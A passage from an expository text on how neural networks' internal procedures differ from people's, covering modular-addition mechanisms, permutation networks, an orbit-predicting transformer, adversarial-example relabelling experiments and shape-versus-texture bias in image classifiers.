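$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta = (-0.87)(-1) + (-0.5)(0) = 0.87$$

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°. The network scores every candidate answer by how closely its position matches this point, and 2 gets the highest score.

The Pizza procedure averages the two points instead. The average of 8 and 6 is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 210°. Doubling 210° gives 420°, or 60°, so the answer is again 2. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its average on the same line through the centre, at either 30° or 210°, and doubling either angle gives 60°. The lines for the twelve answers divide the disc into slices, and the network has to find which pair of opposite slices contains the average.

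A network can double an angle without multiplying the inputs, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. For the average above, the first coordinate of the answer is 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives the second coordinate, 0.61. The point (0.32, 0.61) is at about 63°, and the nearest number is 2. A network with ReLU units can easily compute absolute values, since adding the outputs for $x$ and $-x$ gives $|x|$.

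The Pizza procedure has trouble with opposite numbers, because their average is the centre of the circle whatever their sum. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. In one of Zhong and colleagues' circles, for example, 0 and 1 are 17/59 of a turn apart.

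A person would most likely add 8 and 6 to get 14, then subtract 12. The Clock procedure resembles the movement of an hour hand, but people don't add hours by multiplying cosines on several circles at once. All three methods give the same answer to every sum, so they are different procedures for carrying out the same decision rule.

### How architecture changed the procedure

Zhong and colleagues trained two versions of a one-layer transformer. In a standard transformer, a mechanism called attention sets how much weight each part of the input gets. These weights depend on the input, so attention can multiply one input by another. In the second version, these weights were constant. The standard network seemed to use the Clock procedure, while the constant-attention network seemed to use the Pizza procedure.

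The network represents each of the two numbers as a list of values called an embedding. One piece of evidence was how the score for an answer changes when either embedding changes slightly. The Pizza procedure uses only the average of the two embeddings, so the same small change to either one has the same effect. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the standard one.

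The scores for correct answers also differed. If $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers on a circle, the Pizza procedure gives candidate $c$ a score of about

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

while the Clock score has only the second factor. The score for a correct Pizza answer therefore depends on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues measured this as "distance irrelevance": the average spread of correct-answer scores among pairs with the same difference, divided by the spread among all pairs. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with standard attention. A value near 0 means that the difference almost determines the score.

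They then removed all but one circle from the embeddings. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for certain differences between the inputs. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs, and was 100% with three circles.

For single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the outputs, but the Clock formula still explained 75%, so a good fit is weak evidence for either procedure. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) confirms this with artificial outputs made to follow one procedure exactly. The terms of the other procedure still explained 81% of the variation in those outputs.

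Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions to see what determines which procedure a network uses. Networks with little learned attention used the Pizza procedure and those with a lot used the Clock procedure, with a sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed more learned attention to use the Clock procedure, perhaps because their ordinary layers did more of the computation. All the networks in this comparison had perfect validation accuracy. Both procedures fit the training data, so the difference came from inductive bias.

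However, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained placed the numbers on circles. Among those with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the procedures those networks used for future study.

### One algorithm or two?

Two papers from 2025, with several authors in common, dispute that the Clock and Pizza networks work differently. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both use an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify any number from 0 to 11. For 8 + 6 modulo 12, the remainders after division by 3 are 2 and 0, which add up to 2. The remainders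 after division by 4 are 0 and 2, which also add up to 2. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases is 2, so the answer is 2.

Circles can do the same job. If consecutive numbers are 120° apart, the circle has only three positions, and a number's position gives its remainder after division by 3. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, but each circle still narrows down the answer. Numbers close to the right answer on one circle are mostly far from it on others, so only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

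McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, five randomly chosen circles at modulus 59, or nine at modulus 5,900, are enough for a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other by a tenth of the maximum score.

They tested the theory on fully connected networks and transformers with one to four layers. Nearly every first-layer neuron computed approximately

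$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi f a}{n} + \phi_1\right) + \cos\left(\frac{2\pi f b}{n} + \phi_2\right),$$

where $n$ is the modulus, $f$ identifies the circle and $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are constants. Fully connected networks could keep their perfect accuracy when sums of such waves replaced the neurons. Later layers of the transformers also contained waves in $a+b$, which a sum of separate waves in $a$ and $b$ can't produce.

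In the second paper, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 networks of each of four architectures and compared the shapes formed by their activity. They grouped the first-layer neurons by circle and plotted each group's activity over all possible inputs. The Clock procedure should give a circle, because only the sum matters, and the Pizza procedure should give a disc. Both kinds of transformer gave a disc, as did a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock example. A fully connected network that received the two embeddings side by side gave a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which becomes the disc when projected onto a plane. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock procedure does not occur naturally.

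They also proved that it can't occur if every first-layer neuron adds one wave for each input. This follows almost directly from the assumption, because such a sum never multiplies the inputs. The conclusion therefore depends on how well the waves fit the neurons. The fit isn't perfect, and they report in an appendix that some neurons in standard transformers also carry a wave in $a+b$. On the two measures from 2023, the averages for the two kinds of transformer still differed, especially for the response to small changes in the embeddings. But the results overlapped, so neither measure always identified the architecture. This suggests that the networks differ in degree and don't fall into two separate types.

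### Levels of description

Whether these networks use the same strategy depends on how much detail the description includes.

| What one compares | Constant attention | Standard attention | A person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | all correct | all correct | all correct |
| General method | combine several circles | combine several circles | add, then subtract the modulus if needed |
| First-layer activity | disc | mostly a disc | no counterpart |
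| Effect of changing either embedding | nearly the same | often different | no counterpart |

McCracken and colleagues relate their result to Marr's three levels and place the shared algorithm at the highest, which concerns what problem a system solves. At that level, every network that adds correctly is alike, including one that has memorised all 3,481 answers. But their claim is about how the networks find the answer, and it excludes both memorising and the person's method. It therefore seems to belong at Marr's middle level, as a description too coarse to distinguish Clock from Pizza.

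Large language models may use related methods. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. To answer "What month is six months after August?", which is 8 + 6 with a modulus of 12, the model uses the same base-10 mechanism as for ordinary addition. It uses circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. Adding in base 10 is closer to what a person does, but using circles is not. The paper also warns against speaking of "the" addition circuit, since several interacting parts perform the addition.

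### The dispute over permutations

Researchers also disagree about networks that combine permutations. The network takes two reorderings of five objects and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 possible reorderings, so there are 120 classes. Unlike in addition, the order of the inputs matters.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains these networks through representations, which assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations. On this account, a network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and finds the answer that matches the product. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) explains them through cosets, equal-sized sets into which the permutations can be divided. For example, grouping the permutations by where the first object ends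 up gives five sets of 24. For the vast majority of neurons, activity was almost constant within each set of at least one such division.

Both descriptions can be true of the same neuron. A neuron that responds only when the first object ends up in second place is constant on each of the five sets. Its activity is also a constant plus a weighted sum of entries from one representation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) analyses functions with both properties. But the accounts differ on whether the network multiplies matrices or tracks which sets the inputs belong to.

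Researchers still disagree about whether cosets or representations are central to how these networks work. McCracken and colleagues favour cosets. They conjecture that networks trained to combine the elements of any group, the mathematical term for structures like these, use exact or approximate cosets, but they had tested only modular addition. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) gives representations the central role and includes experiments on a group of 21 elements in which the order of combination matters.

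### When a different procedure does no harm

The same strategy assumption would be false for a network that adds by the Pizza procedure, but nobody who used the network would get a wrong answer because of it. Distribution shift changes only how often each input occurs, so two procedures that agree on every possible input remain equally accurate under it. If a network adds all 3,481 pairs correctly, no selection of those pairs can lower its accuracy. A procedure is therefore not unreliable merely because it differs from a person's.

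This argument works only with a complete list of inputs, which nobody has for photographs or medical records. It also applies only while the network is unchanged. When Zhong and colleagues removed circles, the Pizza network began to fail on particular pairs of numbers, and the Clock network failed in a different pattern.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Developers often adapt a trained network to new tasks, and a procedure that worked for the original task may then be of little use. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied this with a transformer trained on planetary orbits. The original task was prediction, not classification: given the positions of the planets so far, forecast where they will be next. (Vafa and colleagues did divide each coordinate into 7,000 bins and train with cross-entropy, which worked better than predicting continuous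 values.)

They trained the network on ten million simulated sequences of orbits. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. But good predictions don't require Newton's laws. Kepler could predict orbits from the geometry of ellipses before Newton explained them with a force that also accounts for many other phenomena.

Vafa and colleagues developed an inductive bias probe to find out whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics. A small data set fits many possible rules, so how a network extrapolates from one reveals its inductive bias. In Newtonian mechanics, a system's state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, which determine how they will move. Vafa and colleagues created 100 data sets of 100 examples each, in which the output was a simple function of the state. They fine-tuned a separate copy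 of the network on each data set and compared the copies' outputs for new orbits. If the network had extrapolated from the state, it would have given similar outputs for orbits with similar states. Instead, it often gave different outputs for similar states and similar outputs for very different ones.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force for 1% of the observations, but its predictions were poor. In a larger experiment on the strength of the force, a program searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and some of the formulas didn't contain the distance at all. The program found Newton's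 law all five times when it was given the predictions of a simple model that had received the true state.

The transformer had a harder task than that model because it had to work out the masses and distances from the orbits. The strange formulas are also weak evidence that the network applies a separate law to each sample, because a search program will return some formula even when the predictions are merely inaccurate. There is stronger evidence that the network fails to apply Newton's law, since both the probe and the force predictions support this.

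The probe gave similar results for the board game Othello. Transformers trained on lists of moves almost always predicted legal moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating move lists alike when they led to the same board, and 0.62 for distinguishing lists that led to different boards. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network was especially likely to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, which were the only information about the board that the original task required.

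Training on moves still helped with other tasks. After fine-tuning, the trained transformer correctly identified which player had more pieces 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that training. The network had evidently learned something useful about the board, even though the probe detected little of it. A poor probe score shows only that a network doesn't extrapolate from the state the researchers proposed, not what it uses instead.

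*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the failure on orbits to missing inductive biases, such as a tendency to represent nearby positions similarly. In its experiments, a transformer that could use a long history of observations learned a Keplerian model based on the shape of the whole orbit, while one limited to a short history learned a Newtonian model based on local forces.

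## Relabelling experiments: predictive patterns that people cannot see

To test whether a photograph classifier uses patterns that people can't see, an experimenter can build training images in which those patterns are the best guide to the label. The test doesn't require examining the classifier's internal workings. The best-known experiment of this kind uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a network's answer. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes a famous case in which a network labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, after a change too small for people to notice.

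An attacker makes an adversarial example by calculating the gradient of the loss, as in training, but adjusting the pixels instead of the weights. Each small step raises the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class. The altered images often fool other networks too, even ones with a different architecture, which would be surprising if the attack relied on an accident in one network's weights.

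### Useful but fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the alterations work because they change real regularities in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if, for some $\rho > 0$,

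$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho.$$

It is robustly useful if it still points to the right class after the worst alteration $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$, so that for some $\gamma > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A non-robust feature, in their sense, is useful but not robustly useful.

An invented example shows how a pattern can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose an image has 3,072 values, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 1. The values average 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other. The sign of a single value indicates the right class only 51% of the time, and a person looking at the image would not notice the difference. But the average of all 3,072 values has a standard deviation of only 0.018, so its sign is right 95% of the time. Lowering every value by 0.06 in images of the first class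 gives them the same average as the second class, and the sign is then wrong for 95% of them.

The definition also admits features that nobody would call a pattern in the data. For example, we can take a sound measure of "has ears" and add a meaningless number that is easy to flip, and the result is a feature that is useful but fragile. Ilyas and colleagues concede this, but argue that their experiments rule out such features as an explanation, because a network that had learned only the meaningless part would fail on ordinary photographs.

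### The experiment

Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine kinds of animal. The procedure has five steps.

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Pick a target class for each training image. In the random scheme, every class is equally likely. In the fixed scheme, all images of one class get the same target, so that every dog might become a "cat".
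3. Alter the image in 100 small steps so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the altered image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on the altered images alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, on a scale from 0 to 1. The total change to an image, measured as the square root of the summed squares, could not exceed 0.5. Spread evenly, a change of that size would shift each value by less than 1% of the scale. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with mostly wrong labels.

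Two other groups have repeated the experiment: Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The table gives each network's percentage accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

| Experiment | Images | Original training set | Random relabelling | Fixed relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
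| Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 95.3 | 63.3 | 43.7 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Nine kinds of animal | 96.6 | 87.9 | 64.4 |
| Springer and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 94.1 | 46.8 | 21.9 |
| Springer and colleagues | Nine kinds of animal, low resolution | 94.8 | 49.2 | 38.3 |
| Crawford and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 94.1 | 62.0 | 33.4 |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the animals, so every result is well above chance. The size of the effect is less certain, because scores under the fixed scheme ranged from 21.9% to 43.7% on the same photographs.

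The fixed scheme is the more demanding test. If every dog carries the label "cat", the dog's visible shape predicts that label perfectly, and a network could fit the training set by learning that a dog's shape means "cat". It would then get every ordinary photograph wrong. The CIFAR-10 network trained by Ilyas and colleagues instead got 43.7% right. It gave the shifted label for only 16.2%, so it had relied more on the invisible pattern than on the visible one.

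Ilyas and colleagues also ran a control with a network made resistant to small alterations by adversarial training, which alters each training image to maximise the loss before the optimiser updates the weights. Small changes rarely make such a network predict the target class, so images altered against it carry little of the target's invisible pattern. A new network trained on these images with the fixed labels learned the visible pattern instead, scoring 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones.

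### Removing the fragile patterns

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile patterns from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked another image at random and changed it until both images produced matching values in the resistant network's last layer before the output. They gave the changed image the training image's label. Any pattern that the resistant network doesn't use should then come from the randomly chosen image, and so carry no information about the label. For comparison, they built a second set in the same way using an ordinary network.

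| Training | Ordinary images | Altered by up to 0.25 | Altered by up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the resistant network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, which is good evidence that the weakness comes partly from the data. But the network was still much easier to fool than the one with adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found a wider gap under a stronger attack of another kind, with accuracy of 2.0% for the network trained on rebuilt images and 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. When they examined the first network, it seemed to have gone back to using fragile patterns, so the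 rebuilding had not removed them all.

### A valid rule for the task as posed

A network that had only memorised the altered images and their labels would do no better than chance on new photographs. The patterns must therefore carry information about the true class in ordinary images. They were also predictive on a second test set of new photographs collected in a similar way to CIFAR-10, on which the networks scored 55% after random relabelling and 44% after fixed relabelling.

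The designers asked for a rule that predicts the labels of photographs from a certain source, and a rule based on patterns that people cannot see partly meets that request. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because people, not the loss function, decide which alterations should make no difference. They add that an explanation of a network that relies on these patterns can't be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people.

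Giving up the patterns also lowered the accuracy of the network with adversarial training by 4.5 points on ordinary images. This resembles the case of the surgical ink in the skin-lesion photographs, where the most accurate rule had to use a cue that the designers didn't want. A different training method might lose less accuracy, however. Ilyas and colleagues construct a simple case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust rule exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it.

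The experiment shows that fragile patterns are enough for moderate accuracy and that an ordinary network responds to them. It does not show how much of an ordinary network's 95% accuracy depends on them, and visible cues may account for most of its correct answers on unaltered photographs. The patterns can also cause errors when nobody has tampered with the image. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test photographs on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes this to non-robust features. Of any two networks, each will do better on some images, so such photographs are weak evidence without the causal tests that the paper also reports.

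### Features, bugs, or both

The online journal Distill published a set of responses, which Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) introduce in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. One objection was that the new network might not have learned only invisible patterns. Altering an image towards "cat" may add faint traces of visible cat features, which a network could combine over thousands of images. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy under random relabelling. The objection is weaker against the fixed scheme, where the full visible shape of the original object outweighs any faint trace of the target.

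In another response, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran presented adversarial examples that fool one network but not others, and from which a new network can't learn anything useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They claim that useful fragile patterns are enough to make networks vulnerable, and that other causes may add to the problem.

Crawford and colleagues repeated this work and tried to measure how common each kind is. To build examples of Nakkiran's type, they altered images so that one network gave the target answer while a group of similar networks kept the original one. New networks trained on these images scored roughly at chance, with 11.3% under random relabelling and 7.8% under fixed relabelling. After a random crop, flip, small rotation or change of colour, the attacked network returned to the original answer 86% of the time,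 while ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95% of the time.

To classify adversarial examples in general, Crawford and colleagues ran each one through four networks that differed from the attacked network only in their random seed. They measured how much the alteration changed the four networks' average output, and divided this by the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 0 indicates a fault specific to the attacked network, which they call an adversarial bug. A score near 1 indicates that the other networks also classify the altered image as a different class.

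The mix depended on the size of the alteration. When each colour value could change by at most 1 step out of 255, 64% of successful attacks scored below 0.1. The share fell to 40% at 3 steps, 15% at 5 and 0.2% at 8. Very small changes thus mostly exploit weaknesses specific to one network, while somewhat larger ones nearly always manipulate patterns that the networks share.

Different training methods also reduce the two weaknesses. A method that makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights reduced the share of bugs at the smallest alteration from 64% to 28%. It did not make the shared patterns harder to manipulate, but adversarial training did.

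Using the score means assuming that networks with different seeds learn the same patterns from the data. That is plausible for these image classifiers but not for the BERT models, whose rules differed from seed to seed. Networks of one architecture could also share a weakness that has nothing to do with the data but would count as a pattern in the score. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that there is probably no sharp boundary between such weaknesses and patterns in the data.

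*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that a major cause of adversarial examples is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features interfere with one another. This interference and useful patterns in the data could both contribute.

### Do the patterns help under other training methods?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a pattern can predict labels without being otherwise useful. For example, if someone stamps a meaningless mark on every training image of a class, the mark predicts that class. They argue that a real feature, such as one people use, should be useful under many training methods.

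The researchers compared supervised learning, which uses labels, with three methods that don't. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise two altered versions of the same image as related. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. After training a network by each method, they fitted a linear classifier to the features it had learned. They then divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural images.

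Li, Wang and colleagues used training images rebuilt from a resistant network and from an ordinary one, as in the companion experiment, rather than the relabelled images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On a harder set with 200 classes, the figures were 0.67 and 0.13. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

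The new results narrow the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but do not refute it. They said that the patterns help to predict labels, and the new results support this for supervised learning. A network that learns to fill in missing patches gains little from learning a faint pattern that matters only for the label. The patterns were still of some use in other methods. With 200 classes, guessing would score about 0.01 or less on this scale in any method that learned reasonably well, far below 0.13. Whether that makes the patterns "real" depends on accepting usefulness across methods as the criterion.

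### Fragments of things people recognise

Some of the patterns may be more familiar than they look. Springer and colleagues distinguish fragile patterns that are accidents of the data set from those that are parts of something visible, such as the texture of a dog's nose. A small change to the image can disrupt the texture while leaving the dog recognizable. If a network relies on the texture, its adversarial examples will look like noise, even though the texture is part of a feature people know.

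To find out whether networks learn such fragments, Springer and colleagues trained them on relabelled images and tested them on photographs rebuilt from a resistant network, in which, in principle, only robust features predict the class. A network that had learned only coincidental patterns in the data set should score no better than chance. One trained with fixed relabelling should score below chance, because it has learned to connect visible shapes with the wrong labels.

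Networks trained with fixed relabelling scored 22% to 24% on the animal photographs, where chance is 11%, but only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. With random relabelling, they scored 24% to 31% on the animals and 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10, though leaked visible features could account for part of that. The results are evidence of fragments in both data sets, more clearly for the animals, and are also consistent with many patterns having no visible counterpart. Such entanglement could also explain why rebuilding images from a resistant network did not remove every fragile pattern.

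### Artefacts or regularities that people miss

Buckner accepts that the relabelling results rule out random noise as the whole explanation, but he denies that the patterns must therefore be properties of the objects themselves. They may be artefacts, which carry information but arise partly from the way a system processes its input. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, shows where the light source is, but its shape depends just as much on the lens. Buckner used to cycle through a German forest where flickering sunlight reliably gave him a visual migraine. The jagged pattern he saw perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, even though it wasn't part of the forest.

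His mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. When someone approximates a signal that has a sudden jump by adding smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number removes it. An analyst can use the overshoot to find exactly where the jump is, even though the sum gives a false value for the signal there. A network's layers might likewise create patterns that predict the label but would mislead anyone who took them for facts about animals.

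But a pattern isn't necessarily an artefact because people can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see bold contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to humans, which may be essential to understanding a mating display. Buckner also points to protein folding, where the program AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins at its first competition. He speculates that it may have used complex patterns across the whole protein that people cannot grasp.

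This is an old puzzle about which rules deserve trust when several fit the same evidence. The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" as green before some future time and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", much as every training image in the stars and moons task supported both shape and location. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because they have always used it. W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped human judgements of similarity to track properties that helped our ancestors survive. Buckner notes that this gives people some reason to trust the patterns they notice but no reason to dismiss those they miss, especially in fields where our ancestors had nothing to gain from good judgement.

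He proposes three ways to make progress: working out which design choices produce which kinds of pattern, checking whether the same pattern appears under very different methods, and testing whether altering a pattern changes anything else. The evidence on the second is mixed so far, since the patterns recur across architectures but fade when the training method changes. The third suits proteins better than photographs, because editing a photograph can't change the animal that was photographed. If changing a pattern in a protein alters how the protein folds, the pattern is more than an artefact.

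What counts as an artefact depends partly on the purpose, so even a complete account of where a pattern comes from might not settle whether to use it. Most photographers try to avoid lens flare, but the director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with it. Similarly, using a pattern people cannot see may be acceptable for sorting a private photograph collection but not where someone has a motive to alter the images.

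## Comparing networks with people on the same images

The relabelling experiments involved no people, so they can't show whether people and networks also differ in how they use cues that both can see. Researchers test this by giving both the same images and comparing which cue decides the answer when two conflict, which images each gets wrong, and which parts of an image most affect each one's answer.

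### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these images from 16 everyday categories using style transfer, an algorithm that redraws a photograph of one object with the surface of another. They used only object and texture pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly.

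People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing. They then clicked on one of 16 category icons. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks had been trained on ImageNet and chose from the same 16 categories. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either of the two cues.

| Observer | Answers by shape | Answers by texture |
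|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Shape bias counts only the answers that match an image's shape or texture, so it doesn't measure how well a network recognises shapes. A network that named the shape in 9 of 1,000 images, the texture in 1 and something else in the other 990 would have a shape bias of 90%. Geirhos and colleagues note that many of their images were hard for both people and networks.

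The preference for texture depended heavily on the training data. The researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs.

A network needs to learn little about whole outlines to do well on ordinary ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, with no information about how they fitted together. Its five best guesses included the correct label 70.0% of the time when it was trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, and 10.0% of the time when it was trained and tested on the repainted version.

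### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the finding. They point out that style transfer copied colours and small pieces of outline along with the texture. It also filled the background with the texture, so the texture class took up more of the image than the shape class. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased their answers towards shape.

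In their own experiment, they weakened one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They used 50 images from each of the 16 categories and tested 20 people, who answered by clicking written names. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as the outline of an ear. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges reduced the texture, and converting the image to grey removed the colour. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the same observer's accuracy on the original images.

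| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues broke up local shapes using a 6 × 6 grid, but only a fifth when they reduced the texture. Each piece of the grid was about 37 pixels wide and kept its texture, so a network that relied on fine texture alone should have lost little accuracy. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. The architecture alone doesn't determine this reliance, because the same architecture with a modern training recipe kept more than twice as much accuracy when local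 shapes were broken up.

The comparison between local shape and texture is weaker than it looks because the two operations removed different amounts of information. Burgert and colleagues found that the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information in an image, while the smoothing filter, at almost the same setting as in the experiment, left 52% of the texture. Accuracy should fall more when more of the cue is missing. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, and they acknowledge that such artefacts could affect the results.

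### Why the two methods disagree

One experiment measures which cue determines a network's output when texture and shape conflict, and the other measures whether the network can still classify an image without texture. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each class, with texture contributing 3 points and local shape 2, and any class with more than 1 point beats the classes that have no evidence. The network classifies a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, by 3 points to 2. But if someone removes the texture from an ordinary cat, the shape still supplies 2 points, so the network still classifies it as a cat, even though texture determines the output whenever the two cues conflict.

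The two research groups also define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues define it as any pattern whose statistics stay the same across a region, so they would count a picture filled with small bottles as a "bottle texture". Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape. A network that responds to these outlines could therefore seem to rely on texture in one experiment and on local shape in the other.

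Neither result means that a standard ResNet-50 sees as people do, because people lost less accuracy whichever cue was removed and answered very differently when cues conflicted. The removal experiment shows that people, like CLIP, can usually classify an image from the remaining cues. It doesn't show that people rely mostly on shape.

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on satellite and medical images. The networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour. Fields and residential areas have characteristic textures but no standard outline, so relying on texture is a reasonable way to classify satellite images.

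### Error consistency

Tests of particular cues can't detect a difference that nobody thought to look for. Researchers can avoid choosing cues in advance by checking whether two observers make mistakes on the same images. Observers with the same strategy should find the same images hard. But two observers who are usually right will agree on most images even if their strategies differ, so Geirhos corrects for chance agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa.

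If observers $i$ and $j$ have accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$ and their errors are unrelated, the share of images that both get right or both get wrong will be

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i\,p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j).$$

With $c_{\text{obs}}$ for the share actually observed, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Error consistency is 0 when two observers agree as often as chance predicts, 1 when they err on exactly the same images, and negative when they agree less often than chance predicts.

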